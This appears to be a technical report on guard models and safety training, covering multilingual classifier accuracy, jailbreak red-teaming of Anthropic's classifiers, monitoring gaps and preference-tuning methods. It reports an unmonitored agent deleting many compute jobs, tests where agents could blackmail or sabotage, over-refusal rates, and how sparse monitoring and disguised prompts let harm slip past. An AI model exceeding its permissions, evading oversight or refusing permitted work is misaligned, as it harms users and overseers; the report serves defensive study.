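The most common fix is to translate the training data into other languages. PolyGuard's developers translated WildGuard's data to cover 17 languages and trained on it. PolyGuard's F1 on the Arabic prompts is 84.9%, while WildGuard's is 17.3%. Translation probably accounts for much of this gain, although the two guards are also built on different models. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages and made Arabic about 5% of the total. Other developers have used reinforcement learning to train multilingual guards.

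Qwen3Guard's result depends on strict mode. In loose mode, its F1 is 74.8% in English and 43.5% in Arabic, apparently because it rated many of the Arabic prompts controversial instead of unsafe. An operator who chose loose mode after testing in English could miss a large share of harmful Arabic prompts.

Good results on translated prompts don't guarantee good results on responses. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,440 responses from three Arabic chatbots, and the labelers judged 610 of them unsafe. We can calculate the false-alarm rates from the study's recall and accuracy figures.

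| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | 3% |
| At least two of the three agree | 28.5% | 3% |

PolyGuard missed 93% of the unsafe responses, even though it had done well on the Arabic prompts in RTP-LX. It also had an F1 of 77.2% on Arabic responses in the Qwen team's test, but those responses came from the same family of data as its training set. Training on translated text seems to have helped PolyGuard recognise Arabic text similar to its training data, and the chatbots' responses were probably less similar.

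The measured recall for Qwen3Guard is probably higher than its true recall. The researchers chose the sample so that at least one of the three guards had flagged about half of the responses. Qwen3Guard flags far more than the other two, so many of the unsafe responses in the sample are likely ones it had already caught. Its lead over the other two is too large for this to explain fully. Combining the guards by majority vote didn't help, because the two weaker guards usually outvoted the stronger one.

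Such misses can also distort safety tests that use a guard as the judge. Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of responses from a chatbot called Karnak as unsafe, the highest rate of the three chatbots, while PolyGuard flagged only 0.8%, the lowest rate. A company that relied on PolyGuard would have picked Karnak as the safest.

### Dialects and scripts

People often write to chatbots in a dialect. The Arabic prompts in RTP-LX come from speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic, so WildGuard's low score on them may be partly due to difficulty with dialects.

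Abdelnasser and colleagues used a language model to translate 8,270 harmful prompts from standard Arabic into five regional varieties. They tested three chatbots and used Qwen3Guard to judge the responses. Karnak's rate of unsafe responses, with each type of harm weighted equally, rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 25.4% in the regional varieties. Fanar's rate rose from 11.4% to 12.9%, and ALLaM's showed no clear change. An output filter can therefore have more harmful responses to catch when prompts are written in a dialect.

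The study provides much less evidence about how well guards handle dialects, because more than 98% of the responses that people labelled were in standard Arabic, even when the prompt was not. The researchers say that guards' performance on responses in dialect has not been studied.

When a filter treats dialect differently, the cause may be the dialect itself or just unfamiliar spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers add random typing errors to a prompt in standard American English until a language-and-image model rates the misspelled version as just as different from the original as the dialect version is. They then compare the filter's verdicts on the misspelled and dialect versions. If dialect changes the verdict more often than typing errors do, unfamiliar spelling alone can't be the reason.

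The same language can also be written in more than one script. Bangla speakers may use Bangla script, spell Bangla words in Latin letters, or mix in words from other languages. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested how well classifiers trained on one form handle the others, using macro-F1, the F1 score averaged across labels. Classifiers trained on Bangla script or on mixed text scored between 76% and 87% on both forms, but only 39% and 43% on Bangla in Latin letters. A classifier trained on Latin letters scored 80% on that form, 45% on Bangla script and 35% on mixed text.

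Results were stable only when the training data included Latin-letter text and at least one of the other forms. The researchers' own classifier, also called BanglaShield, lost 3.5 points when they converted prompts from Bangla script to Latin letters, compared with an average drop of 7.8 points for six general-purpose language models. BanglaShield classified 81.7% of the prompts correctly in all three forms. A company with Bangla-speaking users would need to test its guard on each form they use, because a good score on Bangla script does little to predict the score on Latin letters.

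## Why harmful text passes even a good guard model: missing context and unscreened traffic

A guard model can only judge the text it receives. It may receive a response without the question that makes it dangerous, or receive nothing because the traffic takes a route with no filter. Better training fixes neither problem. Most tests don't reveal them either, because a test gives the guard every item, usually with the context needed to judge it.

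### Harm that depends on context

The sentence "Yes, you can take all of them at once" is harmless after a question about library books and dangerous after one about sleeping pills. A guard that gets only the response has to give it the same score both times, so any threshold that blocks the dangerous answer also blocks the harmless one.

The missing context can also be several turns back. Suppose someone writes that they want to hurt a former partner and ten messages later asks when a particular gym closes. The question looks like any other request for opening hours, and a guard that checks each exchange separately will pass it.

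The same problem arises with agents because they work in steps. Opening a customer database, compressing a file and uploading it to an outside server are each routine office work, but together they may be data theft. In Yang's tests, too, the danger of an upload depended on the file. What the file contains and whether the user asked for the upload may be clear only from earlier steps.

Giving the guard the whole conversation takes more computation. In a conversation of 20 exchanges with 500 tokens each, a guard that checks each exchange once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that starts again from the beginning after every exchange processes 105,000. Storing the guard's intermediate calculations avoids most of the repeated work.

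Even a whole conversation may not give a guard model enough context to recognise harm. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. Keeping the data reduces privacy, and some customers chose the service on the condition that Anthropic stored nothing.

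### Judging a response together with its prompt

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were two guard models, one that checked the prompt and one that checked the response without seeing the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two gaps. The prompt guard could miss a harmful request scattered through a long, otherwise harmless prompt, and the response guard could miss a harmful response that made sense only when read with the prompt.

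Disguising a request usually makes the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly when they were asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single guard that checks the prompt first, then checks the response in the context of that prompt as the generator writes it. The guard that had screened prompts, a retrained version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked on whole exchanges without special training for the task.

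To compare the two systems, Anthropic had testers look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. A method that got harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, so neither could do better by blocking more.

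The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The amount of computation rose by about 50% because a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now judged the responses.

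These counts are so small that, if the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different generators, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. Including two later versions, which also judge whole exchanges, strengthens the evidence. The three versions together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old pair, so large an improvement would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat the queries as independent, although one tester may send thousands.

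In Anthropic's production traffic, the share of refused requests fell from 0.073% with the old pair of classifiers to 0.038% with the exchange classifier, which also takes the prompt as input. One possible reason is that the prompt can make a harmless response look less suspicious, as when a paragraph about nerve damage follows a question about a patient's symptoms. However, Lek and colleagues found that some guards flag safe responses when the prompt is unsafe, so adding the prompt can also cause false alarms.

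### A cheap first check

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a small guard checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger guard. The small guard never blocks anything, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger guard, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The small guard cost about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large guard costs 3 units per exchange, running it on 100 exchanges costs 300 units. In the cascade, running the small guard on all 100 exchanges costs 100 units and running the large one on the ten it receives costs 30, for a total of 130. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost. The actual system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from a newer model and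 faster software.

A cascade can miss more than either of its parts. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the two together catch only 88%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its earlier tests. In the new tests, the cascade had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as the exchange classifier. None of the five gave answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the test programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find methods that could.

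### Using the generator's own calculations

The largest saving came from replacing the small guard with a linear probe. For every token, a generator computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

The probe adds little computation because the generator has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a generator with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

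Training the probe was harder because, as with Alibaba's streaming guard, the training data had no labels for single tokens. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. Instead of locating the token where the harm began, as the Qwen team did, Anthropic changed how much each token counts in training:

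`weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)`

Here `z_t` is the probe's logit for harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and `τ` is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. If three points in a harmful response have averages of −4, 0 and 3, their relative weights are 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating the opening safe. In a harmless response, the same formula puts most of the weight on the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, which could wrongly stop the response. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag.

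The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. Harmful answers got past it in about 1.4% of these exchanges. It missed slightly more than the Haiku 4.5 guard and less than the smaller guard from the cascade, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of the two separate guards, so one could more often catch what the other missed. This suggests that a company gains more from adding a different kind of detector than from adding a second guard of the same kind. The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly inflates the result, but weighting them equally did nearly as well.

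In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a Haiku 4.5 guard. For those exchanges, the verdict combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the guard's at 0.45. The table compares all four systems, with the compute used by the old pair set to 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused |
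|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and response | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic ran it on the month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic mentioned earlier, without letting it affect users, and it would have refused about 0.05% of requests. That rate is far below the 0.38% of the first Constitutional Classifiers, but above the roughly 0.036% of the earlier cascade, which had no probe.

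Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. One vulnerability is too little data to show that the system is even safer than the cascade before it, so the evidence that it is cheaper to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

All these tests were about weapons. Bullying and bad medical advice have vaguer boundaries, so seeing the prompt might help a guard for those topics by a different amount. The vulnerability rates count methods that worked on most of the questions, not individual harmful answers that got through, so they aren't miss rates.

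### When the generator is more capable than its guard

Operators usually choose guards that are smaller than their generators, to limit cost and delay. A generator may therefore write text that its guard can't process accurately, such as an advanced chemical procedure or a long program with a hidden fault. The guard then has to classify the text by its surface features.

However, a model needs less skill to recognise a dangerous subject than to write about it well. A small guard model can therefore work as the first stage of a cascade, where it can flag everything close to the subject but will raise more false alarms.

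Wu and colleagues used the TRACE benchmark to test small and large versions of several guards on the reasoning that generators write before they answer. The F1 score rose from 65.9% to 82.6% between the two sizes of PolyGuard, but only from 71.8% to 75.7% between the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard. When the prompts were disguised, the F1 of the largest YuFeng-XGuard fell to 39% on reasoning and 35% on final answers.

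Size can't be the only reason for that drop, because one of the generators had 8 billion parameters, the same as the guard. Part of the drop may also come from using F1, which tends to fall when few items are harmful, because a generator that misreads a disguised prompt will seldom write anything harmful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some generators, no filter with much less computing power than the generator can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are in ordinary traffic.

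Using the generator's own abilities can reduce the handicap. A probe does this by reading the generator's activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it responds, so the assessments improve as the model does.

### Hidden reasoning and long responses

An output filter that checks only the final answer misses anything harmful in the reasoning before it, even if the product passes that reasoning to other software.

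In TRACE, 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the final answers were unsafe. Wu and colleagues gave each of the 18 guards the prompt with either the reasoning or the answer. The table shows F1 scores for some of the guards.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
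| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |

WildGuard is close to the leaders on prompts but scores 27 points lower on reasoning. Developers have trained most guards on prompts and finished answers. Reasoning is a different kind of text that may, for example, discuss a harmful option in detail before rejecting it. Even YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on reasoning, missed 13.7% of the unsafe texts and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones.

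To remove only the harmful part of a long text, an application needs its location. The researchers compared the explanations from three families of guards with the passages that the labelling models had quoted as evidence. The word overlap never exceeded 15%. A correct explanation that paraphrased the passage would also score low, so the guards may identify harmful content better than this suggests. But an application couldn't use a paraphrase to cut the passage out.

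Checking the reasoning is also less useful if the generator has learned to leave things out of it, which can happen when training rewards depend on how the reasoning looks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's estimate that its reward calculations accidentally included the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

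A guard model can also miss a short harmful passage in a long response. If 100 tokens in a 5,000-token response are harmful, they make up 2% of the text and would barely change a score averaged over the whole response. Checking the response in blocks would make the passage stand out more, but could separate it from the context that makes it harmful. Scoring each token with all the earlier text available avoids both problems, but may cause more false alarms.

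Neither study covers very long texts. Wu and colleagues limited the generators to 6,000 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when they tested the probe. An agent that works for hours can produce far more than that.

### Traffic that no filter checks

Published miss rates apply to a whole system only if all harmful text reaches the guard. Suppose 2% of harmful exchanges bypass the guard, and it catches 95% of the rest. Then 6.9% of all harmful exchanges go undetected. Raising the guard's recall to 99% would reduce this to about 3%, and two thirds of the remaining misses would be exchanges that bypassed the guard.

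In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many vendors' checks would not have stopped the kind of person the classifiers were meant to stop.

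The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no flagged conversations reached the reviewers. To them, the empty log would have looked the same as one from a period with no harmful requests.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those 11 months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests, which left 62. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

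That is reassuring, but the review could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised. If it checked only the messages from people, as Constantin's description suggests, it could also have missed harm visible only in the model's answers. Anthropic also argues that someone would need repeated conversations over weeks to get meaningful help with a biological weapon. Mowshowitz is less sure, because he thinks a single conversation could help substantially if the person was stuck on only one step.

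The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons from "very low", in its previous risk report in February, to "low". *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, points out that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. According to Mowshowitz, the company's main worry is that it has made similar mistakes elsewhere and not yet found them.

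A filter can also screen only part of the traffic on a route. Anthropic checks its own staff's use of AI agents after the fact, mainly for sabotage and other misconduct by the agents. According to ai.rud.is, it checks 25% of potentially serious actions from the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misaligned AI all happened in this less-checked traffic. If actions were sampled independently at the 0.2% rate, an incident with 100 harmful actions would have an 82% chance of being missed entirely.

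One agent ran outside this monitoring and deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Operators can look for such gaps without judging any text by checking that, on every route, the filter scores as many exchanges as the generator produces. They can also regularly send known harmful test messages through each route and check that the filter reacts. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends both checks and advises operators to keep logging when they switch off blocking. If the classifiers on the contractor platforms had still scored and logged the traffic without blocking it, reviewers could have started reading the flagged conversations in May 2025.

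## Preference-tuning: how RLHF, RLAIF and DPO reduce harmful output, and where they fall short

Preference-tuning changes the model that generates the text, so it still has an effect where no filter is working. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example answers, and then apply the methods below to the resulting model.

### From comparisons to a reward

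In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One answer suggests mediation, another suggests damaging the neighbour's car, and a labeller picks the first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise comparisons:

`P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))`

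Here `x` is the prompt, `A` and `B` are the answers, and `r(x, A)` is a score for how well `A` answers `x`. The logistic function `σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))` turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability, just as a guard model's two logits become a probability of "unsafe". If one answer scores 2 points higher, people should prefer it 88% of the time.

Nobody can observe `r` directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

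`loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))`

`y_w` is the preferred answer (the winner), `y_l` is the rejected one (the loser), and `log` is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 higher. Training corrects the reward model more strongly in the second case.

The reward model also learns the labellers' mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

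### The RLHF objective

The generator then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise:

`average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)`

`π(y|x)` is the probability that the generator answers prompt `x` with `y`, and `π_ref(y|x)` is the same probability for the starting model. `KL` (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of `log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)` over the generator's own answers, so it grows as the generator drifts from the starting model. `β` sets the strength of the penalty. With `β` at 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.5 from the reward of an answer that has become 148 times as likely as at the start, because the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5.

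The penalty keeps the generator's text close to the starting model's answers. The reward model learned from those answers, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Without the penalty, the generator might also keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)`

`Z(x)` is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Suppose the starting model has only two possible answers, one safe and one harmful, and is equally likely to give either. If the safe answer's reward is 0.5 higher and `β` is 0.1, the odds become 148 to 1 in favor of the safe answer, and the harmful one still has a probability of 0.7%. A larger reward gap would shrink this further, but no finite gap would bring it to zero.

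### DPO and one worked pair

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model and without having the generator write new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the generator's own probabilities:

`r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)`

Computing `Z(x)` would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

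`loss = −log σ(β × (d_w − d_l))`

`d_w` is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, `log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)`, and `d_l` is the same change for the rejected answer. The table applies the formula to a safe answer and a harmful one, with `β` at 0.1.

| | Change for safe answer | Change for harmful answer | β × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
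| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome B | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The safe answer becomes about seven times as likely in outcome A and about one-seventh as likely in outcome B, but the loss is the same because the gap between the two answers is 5 in both. Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers become more likely in outcome B, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on whether those answers are safe.

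The loss also determines how strongly each pair affects the generator. A pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 once the gap reaches 5, so training concentrates on pairs the generator hasn't yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the generator could degenerate without this weighting. In their 2023 tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at summarisation and short dialogues.

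In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) raised the safety score of the model Falcon 11B from 57.64% to 99.90%, though it got worse at mathematics. The scores came from Llama Guard 3, which caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in Young's later tests, so it may also have missed harmful answers here.

### RLAIF and Constitutional AI

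Human labelling is slow and expensive, and labels go out of date when the safety policy changes. In RLAIF, an AI model makes the comparisons instead. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its AI judge follows written principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and AI feedback also helps produce the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Mu and colleagues object that such general principles leave the judge to decide what is harmful, but a company may need to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone.

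Anthropic has since found other uses for its constitution. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these conversations and tested it on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

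The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of cases, compared with 22% before training. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. This shows that an AI model can use written principles to greatly improve training data, but it isn't a test of RLAIF itself, because the researchers trained on the rewritten answers directly instead of comparing pairs.

### Separate scores for help and harm

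When a single reward combines helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can score well despite being somewhat harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead uses two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A cost above zero means the answer is unsafe. As *BeaverTails* (2023) explains, the method maximises the reward minus `λ` times the cost. During training, `λ` rises when the average cost is above a limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the average is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight.

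The limit applies only to the average cost across prompts. If answers to one prompt have a cost of −3 and answers to another +2, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second prompt still gets unsafe answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "safety compensation".

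The cost model can also be wrong about individual answers. It is trained partly on comparisons, which require it to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example of a safe answer that the original cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80. The paper's own cost model, which is trained on labelled examples instead of comparisons, scored it at 0.05. The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

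*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) adapts Safe RLHF to models that take images as input, and reports a better balance of safety and helpfulness than ordinary RLHF on five test sets.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, dropped both the reward model and the cost model. Their method needs only comparisons for helpfulness and a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for each answer. It changes the pairs before ordinary DPO training:

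| More helpful answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe or unsafe | keeps the pair |
| unsafe | safe | swaps them, so the safe answer wins |
| unsafe | unsafe | discards the pair |

These rules come from giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. This makes `exp(r / β)` zero for those answers in the exact solution above. A generator that matched that solution would never give an unsafe answer, but real training only approximates it.

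SafeDPO also subtracts a safety margin inside the loss when one answer is safe and the other isn't. In the worked pair, a margin of 2 would change the 0.5 to −1.5. The loss would rise from 0.474 to 1.70 and the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.82, so training would keep pushing the two answers apart. *BSO* (2026) points out that the margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the method's objective. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the ideal solution unchanged, because the ideal gap between safe and unsafe answers is already infinite. In practice, a margin of 50 made the generator less helpful.

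Kim and colleagues compared the methods on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Their over-refusal figures include partial refusals.

| Training method | Over-refusal | Harmless answers to 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, only pairs whose winner is safe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

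Training with DPO on helpfulness alone left most answers to unsafe prompts harmful, so preference-tuning makes a generator safer only if the comparisons reward safety. Removing the pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe helped only a little. SafeDPO instead reverses the preference in many of those pairs, so the generator learns directly that the harmful answer is worse. This reversal probably matters more than the margin SafeDPO adds to its loss, because SafeDPO was already much safer with a margin of zero, and adding a margin to ordinary DPO didn't make it comparably safe.

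SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, but it also refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones. With only 200 unsafe prompts, a generator that gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would still have about a 13% chance of a perfect score.

In a separate test, five people rated answers to 100 questions. They judged 94.3% of answers safe for SafeDPO, 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. The helpfulness score fell from 0.87 to about 0.50 with both methods. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all. The researchers suspect that AI judges partly confuse safety with helpfulness, which would hide some of the helpfulness lost in safety training.

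### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues kept an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and added a reward based on rules:

`total reward = R(x, y) + w_1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + w_N × φ_N(x, y)`

`R` is the helpfulness reward. Most of the `φ` terms are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". The weights `w` set how much each term adds or subtracts. Because the language model interprets the text, each type of response needed only 18 to 23 terms, while a word filter might need millions of patterns.

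Suppose a request calls for a refusal, and the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2 points and any refusal 1 point. The rules add 2 points for refusing, subtract 1 for judging the user and subtract 2 for complying. A polite refusal then gets 3 points, a judgmental one 2 and the harmful answer 0. The researchers fitted the real weights so that better answers would score at least one point higher than worse ones.

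This 2024 study compared the method with training on human safety labels. Team members rated answers to 353 prompts, and automatic graders checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat.

| Training | No disallowed content, human rating | Harmless requests not refused, human rating | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
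| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues emphasise the balance between safety and usefulness, where the rules did best. But after training with the rules, about 4% of the WildChat answers still contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% after training on human labels. A company mainly concerned with blocking such content could reasonably prefer the human labels, despite the extra refusals.

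Human labels caused problems too. After the first training run with them, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples of refusals ranked as bad answers. The rules needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grading instructions. The rules also needed a capable grader, as the largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI had used the method since GPT-4. Guard models can supply similar verdicts for training.

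### Safe-completions

Training a model to either comply or refuse makes its behaviour depend heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, its reward is:

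`reward = h × s`

`h` is helpfulness and `s` is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by meeting the request or by offering useful alternatives. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, so four answers to a question about car theft might get the following illustrative scores.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
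| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview and ways to protect a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the reward were `h + s`, the instructions would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a small error in either score could reverse their order. Multiplying `h` and `s` instead gives a clearly dangerous answer a reward of zero, however helpful it is. But in this example a slightly unsafe answer still gets a higher reward than a bare refusal, so training may encourage minor violations when the model fails to find a better answer.

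Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one using refusal training and the other using safe-completion training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated the answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model's answer |
|---|---|---|
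| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

Comparing the two test models gives better evidence than comparing o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways. In the test models, safe-completions improved safety slightly and helpfulness much more. On openly malicious requests, automatic grading showed slightly more violations with safe-completions, though the researchers think these were mostly minor.

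The remaining failures were generally less serious. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third between the test models and by half between o3 and GPT-5. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Still, reviewers rated about one in ten of GPT-5's answers to the illicit-behaviour prompts unsafe or borderline unsafe.

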